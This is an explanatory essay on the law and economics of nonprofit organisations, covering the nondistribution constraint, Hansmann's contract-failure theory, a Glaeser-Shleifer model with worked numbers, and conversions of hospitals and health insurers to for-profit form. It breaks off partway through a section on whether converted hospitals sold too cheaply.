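# Can a nonprofit's promise be trusted when it can convert and enforcement is weak?

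## What does an organisation promise by being a nonprofit?

A nonprofit is an organisation that may earn profits but may not pay them out to the people who control it. Many American hospitals, universities, museums, relief agencies and motoring clubs are nonprofits. *An Introduction to the Law and Regulation of Non-Profit Organizations* (Durham, Scharffs and Durham, 2005) puts the revenues of the country's charities at $939 billion in 2000 and their assets at $2.07 trillion, excluding churches, most of which do not have to report.

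Donors, patients and governments treat nonprofit status as an assurance. People who would hesitate to send money to a relief company will send it to a relief charity, and governments exempt charities from tax on condition that insiders (the directors, managers and founders in control) take no share of the earnings. How far anyone should rely on that assurance depends first on what it covers, which in law is less than many people suppose.

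### What the rule forbids and what it allows

The rule is usually called the nondistribution constraint, a term from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) defines it as a ban on distributing a nonprofit's net earnings to anyone who exercises control over it. A nonprofit can still run a surplus every year, even a large one, provided it keeps the money to spend on its purposes. It cannot issue ordinary shares, because a share gives its owner both a claim on profits and a vote. Since there are no shareholders to choose the board, a body of members, a named outsider or the sitting directors must do so.

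Federal tax law has its own version for charities exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. No part of such a charity's net earnings may "inure" to the benefit of an insider, and lawyers call a breach private inurement. The federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), applies the rule. A dividend is the plainest breach, but the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), which is offered as guidance and not as a statement of law, lists many others. It also defines "insider" broadly, following a 1999 appeals court decision, by who really controls the charity, regardless of its formal structure.

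Most of the forbidden dealings have a lawful twin.

| Dealing | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | Paying dividends to insiders | Keeping it and spending it on the purpose |
| Pay | More than the work is reasonably worth | A reasonable salary, judged against the market |
| Selling property to an insider | A price below fair value | Fair value |
| Renting property from an insider | Rent above the market rate | Rent at or below the market rate |
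| Lending to an insider | Interest-free or poorly secured loans | Commercial rates with adequate collateral |

Except for dividends, the two columns differ in price and terms. Two court cases in the IRS guide show this for loans. The John Marshall Law School lost its tax exemption for 1967 to 1973 after the family that ran it took interest-free, unsecured loans from the school, along with travel money and health spa memberships. In *Griswold*, a 1962 case, insiders also borrowed repeatedly from their organisation, but they paid current commercial rates and put up collateral, and the Tax Court found no inurement. Somebody therefore has to decide what a fair price would have been, often long after the deal. Hansmann thought this so difficult that he preferred a flat ban on deals between a nonprofit and its managers.

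Under the law, any inurement disqualifies a charity from tax exemption, but the IRS now generally revokes exemption only when an organisation no longer functions as a charity overall. Until 1996, revocation was the only sanction the tax code gave the IRS against a public charity. Congress then added a tax on insiders who take too much. If a charity pays its president $1 million for work worth $400,000, the president owes 25% of the $600,000 excess, or $150,000, and a further 200%, or $1.2 million, if nobody corrects the overpayment in time. A manager who knowingly approved it can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000.

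A nonprofit may also own a business. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, gives examples: a Danish foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, a trust is the only shareholder of the *Guardian*'s parent company, and the trust company that controls the American confectioner Hershey also manages the endowment of a school for low-income children. The subsidiary is an ordinary company that can have outside investors and pay them dividends, because the constraint applies only to the nonprofit parent.

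### Why the rule could make a promise believable

Hansmann made the standard argument for the nonprofit form in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) and restated it the following year. In his example, a donor wants to feed hungry children abroad, and a profit-seeking company offers to deliver 100 pounds of dried milk in Africa for every $10 it receives. The donor will never meet the children and has no simple way to learn whether the milk arrived. If the company delivers only 60 pounds, its owners can keep what they saved on the other 40. Because the owners have both the opportunity and a reason to cheat, a sensible donor would not give the company money.

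If a nonprofit made the same offer, its managers could also deliver 60 pounds without the donor finding out. But the money they saved would have to stay inside the organisation, and they could lawfully take home only reasonable pay for their work. Since they would gain little by delivering less than they promised, they would be less likely to do it. The donor still cannot see the milk, but has some grounds for trusting the people who buy it.

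Hansmann calls the donor's difficulty "contract failure", meaning that the buyer cannot use an ordinary contract to police the seller. He also found it among people who give to listener-supported radio or heart research, who cannot tell whether a gift produced any more broadcasting or research or was pocketed by somebody. The same problem arises in nursing homes, where a frail resident pays for care directly but may be in no condition to judge it. In each setting, the nonprofit's charter works as a broader contract that commits all the income to the service.

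Managers who cannot keep the profits have less reason to cheat, though they may still have some. They also have less reason to cut waste, respond to customers or expand when demand grows, and a nonprofit cannot raise money by selling stock. Hansmann concluded that the form has a clear advantage only where contract failure is fairly severe. The mix of nonprofits and for-profit firms across industries is roughly consistent with his conclusion. For-profit firms almost never sell famine relief, nonprofits almost never make industrial equipment, and both run hospitals and day care centres. Hansmann called this evidence "casual empiricism", which is a fair description.

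*Agents Without Principals*, an article in the New York Law School Law Review, points out that an organisation with no shareholders demanding profits can become inefficient, or spend a patron's money on activities the patron would not knowingly pay for. The loss might exceed what an owner would have taken as profit. The ban on distributing profits also doesn't help patrons choose among competing nonprofits, because it applies to all of them.

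*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* raises a different objection, that contract failure cannot explain why nonprofits own breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the goods. It proposes that a shared purpose can motivate managers and staff when there are no shareholders to watch them. This adds to the account of why nonprofits exist, but it does little to weaken the contract failure explanation for relief charities, whose donors still cannot see the milk they pay for.

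### Three promises that people run together

People who call an organisation "a nonprofit" often have three separate commitments in mind: insiders will not receive its profits, its assets will serve a stated purpose, and it will remain a nonprofit. The nondistribution constraint is only the first of these.

Hansmann held that a nonprofit makes an implicit contract with its patrons to devote their money to its chartered purposes, as well as keeping it out of private pockets. The strength of this promise about purpose varies, because some nonprofits, such as social clubs, exist for their members rather than for charity. Some states let these "mutual benefit" organisations give their assets to their members when they close. In 1981 Hansmann called such distributions an "enormous loophole". He argued that under many state statutes of the time, a few people could found a nonprofit nursing home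 with themselves as the only voting members, charge residents more than cost for several years, put the surplus into buildings, then sell the assets, dissolve the corporation and divide the cash.

A charity that wants federal tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) cannot leave its assets to members or shareholders when it dissolves. Under the Treasury regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the assets must go to an exempt purpose, to a government for a public purpose, or to another organisation that a court selects. A charity can write this into its founding articles or rely on state law to the same effect. Relying on state law now takes more care, because *Rev. Proc. 2024-22* (2024) withdrew the IRS's 1982 list of states whose laws were sufficient after many of those laws had changed.

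The regulation protects charitable use in general, which is less than a donor may expect. It lets assets go to "one or more exempt purposes", so under this rule alone, a famine relief agency that closed could leave its money to an opera house. Stricter state laws require the money to go to a similar purpose. Hansmann saw the appeal of this requirement but on balance favoured giving nonprofits more latitude, since a nonprofit often dissolves because nobody needs its services any more.

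Neither of these promises commits the organisation to remaining a nonprofit. The constraint governs what an organisation may do with its earnings only while it is a nonprofit. *Why Not For-Profit?*, by the economists Goddeeris and Weisbrod, notes that if a nonprofit converts to a for-profit form, "that constraint disappears."

Suppose investors buy a nonprofit hospital for its full value of $200 million in cash. No director or manager receives any of the money, which goes to a foundation that makes grants for health care. Nobody has distributed any profits, and the full value of the assets is still in charitable use. But future patients have lost the protection that Hansmann's argument describes, because the hospital's new owners gain when it spends less on nurses.

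State law treats a charity's conversion or dissolution as an ordinary legal event. The Michigan Legislature's *Dissolution of Charitable Purpose Corporations Act* (1965) covers corporations that operate or hold property for charitable purposes, other than religious ones. Such a corporation may merge with a business corporation, amend its articles to become one, or dissolve. Before filing the papers, it must give written notice to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer. The notice gives the attorney general a chance to look at the terms, but the act does not commit the corporation to remaining a charity.

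### Trusts, corporations and the people who watch them

An organisation's legal form partly determines how firmly it is tied to its purpose. In a charitable trust, trustees hold title to property and must use it as the trust's creator directed. Hansmann describes the assets as irrevocably dedicated to the trust's purposes. If those purposes become impracticable, a doctrine called cy pres lets the trustees seek permission to adopt a similar one. They can never dissolve the trust and keep the property.

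Most American charities are nonprofit corporations rather than trusts. A corporation owns its property itself, and its board usually has broad discretion over how to pursue its objectives. Courts and legislatures have applied some trust rules to charitable corporations, to an extent that varies by state. A donor who wants the stricter trust rules can combine the two forms. Durham and colleagues give the example of a gift that a university must hold in trust to establish a medical school, even though its charter states only a general educational purpose.

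The board is primarily responsible for keeping these promises, and its members are insiders. The attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf and can take a board to court. The IRS enforces the federal tax conditions. Its main sanctions, taxing the insider and revoking the exemption, punish violations but don't require an organisation to remain a nonprofit. Hansmann judged in 1981 that the constraint was "often poorly policed".

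It is harder to supervise whether a charity pursues its mission than whether it distributes profits. Brakman Reiser (2011) explains in *Charity Law's Essentials* that donors have limited means of checking whether a charity is true to its mission, and that officials who ruled on the matter would influence what charities may stand for. The law has therefore relied on the nondistribution constraint as a substitute, which is meant to keep people focused on the mission by preventing them from enriching themselves. Brakman Reiser doubts that this is enough and would also require every charity to have a governing group, so that no single person could decide what the mission demands.

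### Three ways round the constraint

If the constraint substitutes for direct supervision, its value depends largely on whether insiders can get round it. They have three main ways to do so.

A conversion is any transaction that leaves investors owning all or most of a nonprofit's business. Later profits can go to the new owners, who may include former insiders. If the buyers pay too little, they also gain value that donors and tax exemptions had already built up. The leading recent case is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which began as a nonprofit in 2015.

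Insiders can also leave the nonprofit as it is and have it do business with companies they have a stake in. It might rent its building from one, buy services from another and sell its most promising assets to a third. The nonprofit distributes nothing, and the profit appears in those companies' accounts. Such deals are lawful at a fair price, so the protection depends on accurate valuation.

The simplest way for insiders to take a nonprofit's earnings is through pay. In 1960, a federal appeals court held in a case about Birmingham Business College that those in control may not withdraw an organisation's earnings under the guise of salary. But the test is whether the pay is reasonable, and the IRS guide refers examiners to the criteria that tax law applies to business expenses, including what comparable services would cost in an arm's-length deal with an outsider. A nonprofit's board can therefore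 pay executives very well and stay within the rule where for-profit companies do the same.

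## When is a promise that can be undone still worth believing?

A nonprofit's insiders gain more from cheating if they can convert it, trade with it through their own companies or pay themselves well. At some point, the gain is large enough that donors and patients should stop relying on the nonprofit's promise. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, built a small economic model that helps locate that point. The model does not require anyone to be altruistic, since even an entirely selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form.

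### How the model works

The founder first decides whether the firm will be for-profit or nonprofit. A customer then pays a price P, and after that the founder chooses the quality q. The customer may see that the quality is poor but cannot prove it in court, so no contract can guarantee good quality. Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, than nonprofit homes did.

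Write c(q) for the cost of quality, which rises faster and faster as quality improves. The firm's profit is then P − c(q). A for-profit founder takes the profit home. A nonprofit founder can only spend it inside the firm, on perquisites such as a shorter working day, longer holidays or a better office. A dollar of perquisites is worth only δ dollars to the founder, where δ is less than 1, because somebody with the cash could buy the same comforts or something better. Either founder also bears a personal cost of b for each unit by which quality falls short of a standard q*, through a bad conscience or a worse reputation. The founders therefore choose q to make these amounts as large as possible:

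- for-profit: P − c(q) − b(q* − q)
- nonprofit: δ[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q)

The customer has already paid, so cutting quality no longer affects P. The for-profit founder improves quality until one more unit would cost b, or c′(q) = b. The nonprofit founder continues until c′(q) = b/δ, which is larger, so quality ends up higher. If δ is one half, a dollar saved on nurses is worth only 50 cents to the nonprofit founder, but the cut damages their conscience and reputation as much as it would a for-profit founder's.

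Customers foresee this. They pay P = z − m(q* − q̂), where q̂ is the quality they expect, m measures how much they care about it, and z is what they would pay for the full standard. A nonprofit therefore gets a higher price, but its founder enjoys each dollar less. With q_n for nonprofit quality and q_f for for-profit quality, the founder chooses the nonprofit form when

(b + m)(q_n − q_f) − [c(q_n) − c(q_f)] > (1 − δ)[z − m(q* − q_n) − c(q_n)]

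The left side is what a for-profit founder would gain if they could promise the nonprofit's quality, and the right side is what the nonprofit founder loses by taking profits as perquisites.

Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, restates the model and gives some numbers to try it on: δ = 0.5, z = 50, b = 1, q* = 3 and a cost of q²/2. Quality is then 1 in the for-profit firm and 2 in the nonprofit. If customers care a lot about quality (m = 20), they pay the for-profit firm 10 and the nonprofit 30, and the founder ends up with 7.5 as an owner or 13 in a nonprofit. If they care less (m = 10), the prices are 30 and 40, and the founder does better as an owner, with 27.5 against 18. The two forms come out level when m is about 16.3. (Glaeser and Shleifer's printed proposition has the forms the wrong way round, but their appendix has them right.)

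In the model, donors also have a reason besides tax to prefer nonprofits. If each additional perquisite brings the insider less pleasure than the last, a gift that pays for more of them leaves the insider less interested in extracting another dollar, so quality rises. A gift to a for-profit firm has little such effect, because the pleasure of extra cash diminishes much more slowly than that of extra perquisites.

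The more a business earns, the more cash its founder gives up by choosing nonprofit status, and Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. They were describing a choice founders make once, at the start. If a nonprofit becomes very profitable later, its founders may no longer prefer nonprofit status.

### What conversion does to the promise

This argument assumes that the firm is still a nonprofit when the founder chooses quality. Glaeser and Shleifer say that the commitment works only if the entrepreneur "cannot pocket the profits by converting" after collecting the money. Their equations leave out conversion, although they knew that American hospitals did convert. They thought the legal limits on how the profits could be used still made nonprofit status "a pretty credible commitment."

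A conversion is dangerous when it happens after the customer pays but before the nonprofit delivers. In Vlassopoulos's version, the founder can choose a new form in every period, but does so before the customer pays. This does no harm, since customers know which incentives apply to what they are buying. The gap between payment and delivery is short for a night in hospital and very long for a gift to an endowment or a research programme.

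Conversion could change the insider's calculation, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that cutting quality would yield 100, and that the insider would count the damage to their conscience and reputation as a loss of 60. An owner would cut quality because they would keep the whole 100, but a nonprofit insider who got only 40 worth of enjoyment out of it would not.

If there is a probability p that the nonprofit converts and the insider keeps 90, the expected gain from cutting quality becomes 90p + 40(1 − p). It equals 60 when p is 0.4, and the insider cuts quality if p is any higher.

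Enforcement can make the promise credible again. At p = 0.5, the expected gain is 65. If enforcement has a chance e of leaving the insider nothing from the conversion, the gain falls to 45(1 − e) + 20, which is below 60 when e is greater than 1/9.

| Probability of conversion | Expected gain from cutting quality (cost: 60) | Chance of enforcement needed to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | None |
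| 0.2 | 50 | None |
| 0.4 | 60 | Any chance above zero |
| 0.5 | 65 | More than 11% |
| 0.75 | 77.5 | More than 26% |
| 1 | 90 | More than 33% |

So even if conversion is certain, a one-in-three risk of losing everything is enough in this example. But this generously assumes that the authorities take back the whole gain and that insiders expect them to. If they recovered only half, the chance at p = 0.5 would have to be above two in nine. The enforcement record is the place to check whether attorneys general act even that often.

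The terms of a conversion matter as well as its probability. If insiders could keep only 50 of the 100, their expected gain would never reach 60, even if conversion were certain. If a charity received the full value, the prospect of conversion would make cutting quality less attractive, because insiders would lose their perquisites and get nothing in return.

Growth is a harder problem. If the surplus from cutting quality rises tenfold, to 1,000, and the personal cost stays at 60, the perquisites alone are worth 400, so the insider cuts quality even with no prospect of conversion. The promise fails as soon as the surplus passes 150. Above that level, blocking conversions would not help, and somebody would have to police the perquisites instead. The personal cost might grow too, since cheating at a famous organisation brings more disgrace. Insiders might also tire of perquisites, but with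 a surplus of 1,000 and a personal cost of 60, they would still cut quality unless they valued perquisites at less than 6 cents on the dollar.

The illustration treats p, the probability of conversion, as given, but insiders can push for a conversion. An insider who enjoys 40 inside the nonprofit gains 50 by converting. If tighter rules on perquisites cut the 40 to 20, the promise would survive a higher probability of conversion, up to about 0.57, but the insider would gain 70 from converting instead of 50. Insiders who do well inside a nonprofit therefore have less reason to convert it, and some evidence fits this. Glaeser and Shleifer report that Hassett and Hubbard (2000) found fewer conversions among nonprofit hospitals that spent a relatively high share of revenue on wages.

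### Commitment and signal

Nonprofit status can reassure outsiders in two ways. In the model, it is a commitment, a restriction that changes what the insider will later want to do, so it works on selfish people as well as generous ones. It may also be a signal that the founder is the kind of person who would keep the promise anyway. A signal is informative only if less scrupulous people would not find it worth sending. Glaeser and Shleifer did not model signalling, but they thought it would be easy to do, because founders who care about quality have more reason to accept nonprofit status.

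Easy conversion undermines a nonprofit's commitment by tempting insiders who would otherwise have kept their word. It also makes nonprofit status a worse signal from the start, because it changes who sets up nonprofits. Suppose an unscrupulous founder could make 100 from a for-profit firm, or 130 from a nonprofit because people trust it. If the nonprofit could never convert, the founder would enjoy only 40% of the 130, or 52, and would choose the for-profit firm. A founder who was sure of converting and keeping 90% would get 117 and would choose the nonprofit. Patrons could then no longer use nonprofit status to tell honest organisations from dishonest ones.

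A signal also goes out of date if the founder it describes retires or is pushed out, whereas a commitment applies to whoever is in charge.

In 1997, Andreas Ortmann and Mark Schlesinger criticised what they called the trust hypothesis, the kind of argument that Hansmann made. They argued that if people trust nonprofits, opportunists will adopt the form and dilute that trust, a problem they called "adulteration". Tax exemption gives opportunists another reason to do so. In *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?*, Malani and David (2008) note that economists call such organisations "for-profits in disguise", and that some firms may be better than others at taking profits as perquisites. If so, the nonprofit form may appeal most to those who can most easily get around its limits on taking profits.

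Malani and David also tested whether nonprofits behave as if their status were a signal. They looked at the websites and telephone directory entries of more than 2,800 hospitals, nursing homes and child care centres, reasoning that a firm with a valuable signal would send it, especially when a mention costs almost nothing. Only a quarter of nonprofits mentioned their status on their home pages, and fewer than 7.5% did so in the directory. More than 35% did not mention it anywhere on their websites. Malani and David say this does not disprove the theory, but an earlier survey they cite also casts doubt on it. Only 56% of parents using nonprofit day care knew it was nonprofit, and 14% said this was important to their choice.

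This is a problem for the signal and for the higher price that is supposed to draw selfish founders to the nonprofit form, but it does less damage to the commitment. In the model, an insider who values perquisites at 40 cents on the dollar has less reason to cut quality, whether or not the customer has noticed the firm's status. Malani and David describe a study of nursing homes by Chou (2002) that found roughly this pattern. Nonprofit homes gave better care than for-profit homes only to residents who had no family to keep watch. Yet those residents did not seem to seek out nonprofit homes. The evidence on quality overall is inconclusive, according to the reviews Malani and David cite, and it may remain so, since quality that a court cannot verify is usually hard for a researcher to measure too.

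*Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, a discussion paper on American nursing homes, comes closest to showing adulteration. It examined what happened when consumers suddenly received better information about quality. The nonprofit share of the market fell as some homes closed and others switched sector, and the lowest-quality nonprofits were the most likely to leave. This suggests that nonprofit status had been protecting some poor homes that patrons could not tell from good ones. It doesn't show that the people running those homes were dishonest, since a home can also be bad because it is badly managed or short of money.

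### Whether reputation could do the same job

Ortmann and Schlesinger's challenge of "reputational ubiquity" is that many for-profit sellers whose quality is hard to judge still keep their customers' trust, because they need a good name to stay in business. If reputation is enough for them, it is not obvious why hospitals or nurseries need a special legal form.

Vlassopoulos extends Glaeser and Shleifer's model to a founder who sells repeatedly. Customers pay for high quality as long as the firm delivers it. After one failure, they pay only for the lower quality they would expect in a single transaction. Whether the threat of this lower price keeps quality high depends on the founder's patience, which economists measure by how much a dollar next period is worth today.

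If a dollar next period is worth less than 50 cents to the founder today, reputation fails and the original model applies. If the founder is patient enough, reputation sustains high quality in both nonprofits and for-profits, and founders prefer to be for-profit because they can keep the cash. At levels of patience between these, only a nonprofit can sustain the better quality for the customers who care about it most. With the numbers Vlassopoulos uses for a figure, that range runs only from 50 cents to about 51.

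The argument is persuasive for customers who eventually find out what they bought. Parents talk to one another about nurseries, and patients' families talk about nursing homes. It is much less persuasive for Hansmann's donor of dried milk, who cannot punish a failure he never discovers. Glaeser and Shleifer similarly suggest that hospitals are often nonprofit because they deal with life and death and rely on donations, while doctors' practices are not, because patients can switch or get a second opinion.

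Reputation also depends on the insider expecting to keep dealing with the public. In Vlassopoulos's model, if everyone knows which period will be the last, the firm cheats in that period. Customers expect this, so the firm has no reason to protect its reputation in the period before, and so on back to the first. An insider who plans to convert, take the money and leave has a last period. Reputation is therefore weak in the same circumstances where conversion weakens the nonprofit's own promise, unless the insider hopes to run the converted company and needs its good name.

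### What insiders do with money they cannot take home

Stopping insiders from taking profits doesn't ensure that they spend the money well. Ortmann and Schlesinger called this the challenge of "incentive compatibility". As Malani and David summarise it, people who can no longer pursue profit may pursue something other than quality, such as an easy life.

A weakness of the model is that it treats perquisites as something the firm buys with profits after it has paid for quality, so a better office does the patient no harm. But Glaeser and Shleifer also count lower effort as a perquisite, and a nurse manager who stops making evening rounds lowers the quality of care. The low value insiders place on free meals may protect patients, but it won't protect them from insiders who value their leisure highly.

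In *Agents Without Principals*, Evelyn Brody argues more broadly that nonprofits and companies come to behave alike. Few large businesses are run by an owner who keeps every dollar saved, though the standard argument compares nonprofit managers with such an owner. She argues that shareholders in most of the business sector lost effective control to managers long ago, so managers run both kinds of organisation, by legal right in nonprofits and in practice in companies. Both kinds also grow alike because they depend on outsiders for resources and tend to copy others in their field.

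In terms of the illustration, a hospital company's salaried manager might receive 50 of the 100 gained by cutting quality, through bonuses and shares. That is less than the personal cost of 60, so the manager would not cut. The nonprofit insider, who receives 40, would not cut either, so the legal form would make no difference. An outsider therefore needs to know how particular managers are paid. But this does not show that the two forms are equivalent, because a company is free to raise the manager's share to 70 at any time, and shareholders who want more profit have reason to ask for it.

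Brody concludes that where customers are poorly informed, the constraint cannot guarantee that a nonprofit does better or worse than a business, and suggests that governments might subsidise particular services instead of the nonprofit form. The first claim is hard to dispute, but a rule can reduce cheating without guaranteeing anything. Glaeser and Shleifer also point out that the constraint can be strengthened by appointing directors who have no use for perks, or donors who want the money spent on the nonprofit's purpose. They suggest this may be why religious bodies that limit their members' consumption run so many schools and hospitals.

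### Staff who came for the purpose

The discussion so far has concerned people who weigh gains against a fixed personal cost. The main reply to the critics is that the nonprofit form raises that cost by attracting people who care about the work and surrounding them with others who do. *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint* (Valentinov 2006) treats the constraint mainly as a way for people to pursue nonfinancial aims directly through a mission, rather than as a way to restrain selfish managers. *Entity and Identity* (Rodrigues 2011) likewise argues that the nonprofit form has a special meaning, an ethos at odds with the profit motive.

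*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* suggests that committed people accept lower pay at a nonprofit because they can be confident that their effort serves its purpose rather than shareholders. Rewards tied to financial results can weaken the wish to do a job well for its own sake, and nonprofits use fewer of them. The essay also cites a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms that linked a clear sense of purpose to better financial results. However, the study measured stock performance, so it applies to companies with shareholders and provides little evidence on whether the nonprofit form creates a sense of purpose.

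Suppose committed colleagues raise the insider's personal cost in the illustration from 60 to 80. The promise holds until the probability of conversion reaches 0.8. If they raise it above 90, the insider is not tempted even when conversion is certain. Norms can therefore do much to keep a promise credible where enforcement is weak and the sums are moderate. They would have to be several times stronger to offset perquisites worth 400.

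Staff and supporters can also act when insiders stray from the mission. The essay describes how people who lend through Kiva, a nonprofit that channels small loans to entrepreneurs in poor communities, went on strike in 2021 over executive pay, opaque interest rates and a growing focus on financial returns. Kiva responded with more detailed reporting. By contrast, Amazon refused when more than 450 of its employees asked it to stop selling facial recognition software to the police.

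The essay's main example is OpenAI. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 730 of 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman was reinstated. He returned within days. The essay presents this as staff defending the mission against a misguided board. But the employees could hold equity in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, so they had a financial reason to want the business to continue, in addition to any belief in its purpose. The episode shows that staff can overrule a nonprofit's board, but not that they will hold it to its promise.

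Staff commitment also depends partly on the rule it is supposed to reinforce. A researcher who takes a pay cut because nobody can take the savings as profit relies on that rule just as a donor does. If conversion looks likely, that researcher has good reason to ask for shares or leave, and the people who remain may be those who would gain most from converting.

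## Who gets the value when a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company?

Few nonprofits convert, and most that do are in health care. Cutler and Horwitz (2000), in *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status*, counted 330 American hospitals that converted between 1970 and 1995, about 7% of nonprofit hospitals. They found 44 in 1995 alone, while Singer (1997), in *The Conversion Conundrum*, put that year's figure at 58. Consumer Reports (2013) looked for a similar wave in other fields and found one only in student lending. Nearly all the evidence on who gets the value a nonprofit has built from gifts, tax exemptions and past surpluses therefore comes from hospitals and health insurers.

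### The legal routes

Most often, a company buys the nonprofit's assets and the nonprofit keeps the money. In 1985 the Hospital Corporation of America (HCA) paid about $265 million for Wesley Medical Center, a Methodist hospital in Wichita, Kansas. About $40 million of that paid off the hospital's debt. Most of the remaining $225 million endowed the Kansas Health Foundation, and the Methodist Church received about $32 million over three years for a second health fund. By 1996 the Kansas Health Foundation had assets of $377 million. Charities that receive sale proceeds this way are called conversion foundations.

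State law determines which other routes are open.

| Route | What the nonprofit does | What should stay in charitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Asset sale | Sells its business to a company and carries on as a charity | The price, less debts |
| Merger | Combines with a company, which takes over its assets and debts | Payment for its net worth |
| Change of charter | Amends its articles to become a company with shareholders | The new shares, or cash of equal value |
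| Dissolution and transfer | Closes and hands what is left to another charity | Everything left after debts |

Leases and joint ventures can have much the same effect. In 1995 HealthOne, a nonprofit hospital system in Denver, put its hospitals into a company it owned equally with Columbia/HCA, as HCA was then called. HealthOne kept half the board seats and a veto, but Columbia ran the hospitals day to day under an exclusive management contract.

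### What the charity is owed

However a charity converts, its full value must stay in charitable use. Frost (2002), in *Financing Public Health Through Nonprofit Conversion Foundations*, traces this rule to the law of charitable trusts. (Frost had advised Kentucky's attorney general in a conversion case, so he was not neutral.) The rule covers everything the organisation owns, whatever the source. If donors gave $1 million to found a hospital in 1920, and decades of patients' fees have made it worth $200 million, the full $200 million must stay in charitable use. This is because the founders chose to work for the public's benefit, and nobody has since acquired a right to the profits.

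Frost describes a range of prices acceptable to both sides. A buyer will pay no more than the present value of the income it expects, and a nonprofit should accept no less than the present value of the services its beneficiaries will lose. If the buyer's limit is $200 million and the nonprofit's is $120 million, a sale at $125 million leaves both better off, but the buyer gets $75 million of the $80 million gain. A rule that demands full market value pushes the price towards the top of the range.

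If a company's board agrees to sell it for too little, its shareholders stand to lose money and can vote against the deal. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the attorney general has to object on the public's behalf.

The proceeds must usually go to a purpose similar to the old one, and some courts have read this strictly. Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles wanted to lease its buildings to a for-profit company and spend most of the rent on free clinics for the poor. California's attorney general objected, and in 1977 an appeals court agreed that the hospital's articles of incorporation committed it to running a hospital, even though the court was willing to assume that the clinics would be a worthy use of the money. Under this reading, a nonprofit that gets a fair price can still break its promise about assets by spending the money on a different good cause.

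### How insiders gain from a low price

Suppose a nonprofit health plan is worth $200 million, but an appraiser who relies on its managers' gloomy forecasts values it at $50 million. Investors set up a company that takes over the plan and pays $50 million to a charitable foundation. The managers contribute $10 million of that for 20% of the company, the same price per share as everyone else. Their shares are worth $40 million, so they gain $30 million. The other investors gain $120 million, and the charity loses $150 million.

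The managers don't need to be rich to do this. If the company borrows $40 million of the purchase price, a fifth of the shares costs only $2 million. Those shares are worth $32 million after subtracting the debt.

The outcome depends heavily on how the charity takes payment. Suppose it accepts 80% of the shares instead of cash and sells the managers the other 20% for the same $10 million.

| | Fair price in cash | Low price in cash | Low price, charity keeps 80% of the shares |
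|---|---|---|---|
| Charity ends up with | $200m | $50m | $170m |
| Managers gain | $0 | $30m | $30m |
| Other investors gain | $0 | $120m | $0 |

Taking shares, as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2025, protects a charity from most of the damage of a bad appraisal. But it doesn't reduce the managers' gain, and it leaves the charity's wealth tied to one company.

The managers also gain 20 cents from each dollar off the price and lose nothing, even if they would never see this as taking money from a charity. They may sincerely believe the low forecast, since they also know better than anyone what could go wrong.

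### Health plans in California and Maryland

In two early California conversions, of Family Health Plan in 1985 and Health Net in 1992, the plans' managers acquired shares. The attorney general took Family Health Plan's founder, Robert Gumbiner, to court, and the dispute reached a state appeals court in 1990. Singer cites the case alongside hospital cases from Massachusetts and Tennessee.

Comparing the price charity received with the company's stock market value a few years later, as critics of such deals often do, can exaggerate the loss. If a plan sells for $50 million and is worth $200 million two years later, but shares in similar plans have doubled, the fair price was nearer $100 million. Some of the growth may also come from capital that the plan could raise only after converting. Rival bids at the time of sale are better evidence. Gertler and Kuan (2004), in *Are Nonprofits Efficient?*,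 describe a case in which public scrutiny set off a bidding war and the price of a nonprofit rose fifteenfold. Growth after the sale cannot explain that increase, because the bidders were competing for the same business.

Blue Cross of California, a much larger insurer, told regulators that it needed money to compete. As a nonprofit, it could not sell stock, and it said it could not issue tax-exempt debt either. (Congress had withdrawn the federal tax exemption of Blue Cross plans in 1986.) The regulators let it develop a for-profit business, which became WellPoint. Blue Cross itself remained a nonprofit, so its managers could describe the change as a restructuring. State officials pressed for the charitable value regardless of the legal form. As a result, about $3.2 billion went to two new charitable foundations in 1996, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

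In 2001 WellPoint agreed to buy CareFirst, the Blue Cross insurer in Maryland, but the state's insurance commissioner blocked the sale in 2003. Maryland's legislature then barred CareFirst from converting for five years and gave state officials what Brody's *Whose Public?* calls extraordinary power over its board. These measures dismayed regulators in Delaware and the District of Columbia, whose residents could also subscribe to affiliated plans. Blue Cross insurers in North Carolina and New Jersey dropped their own plans to convert.

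Refusing a sale keeps an insurer nonprofit, but patients and policyholders benefit only if it then behaves as a nonprofit should. Refusal also means the sale can't fund a foundation that might have done more good with the money. Maryland's decision to refuse the sale of CareFirst makes most sense if officials doubted that the price was fair, or thought CareFirst's conduct as a nonprofit was worth more than any price on offer.

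Governments can themselves stand to gain from the proceeds. New York's legislature allowed Empire Blue Cross to convert on condition that 95% of the money went to the state. When Brody wrote, the money was in escrow pending a court challenge. Brody objects that nonprofits' assets do not belong to the government. The law was less clear for Blue Cross plans than for hospitals, because many of the plans were mutual organisations that existed for their subscribers, and it was debatable whether they owed anything to charity. Kentucky had to litigate over Anthem's 1993 merger with the state's Blue Cross plan, and settled for $45 million, which was used to create the Foundation for a Healthy Kentucky.

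### Whether hospitals sold too cheaply

In *Hospital Conversions*, Sloan, Taylor and Conover (2000) evaluated sale prices by estimating the return buyers would earn on their purchases. A buyer that expects to earn more than its cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders require, has bought cheaply. They studied ten changes of ownership in North and South Carolina, visiting each hospital for two days to learn the terms. Five were sales or joint ventures that moved a private nonprofit hospital into for-profit ownership.

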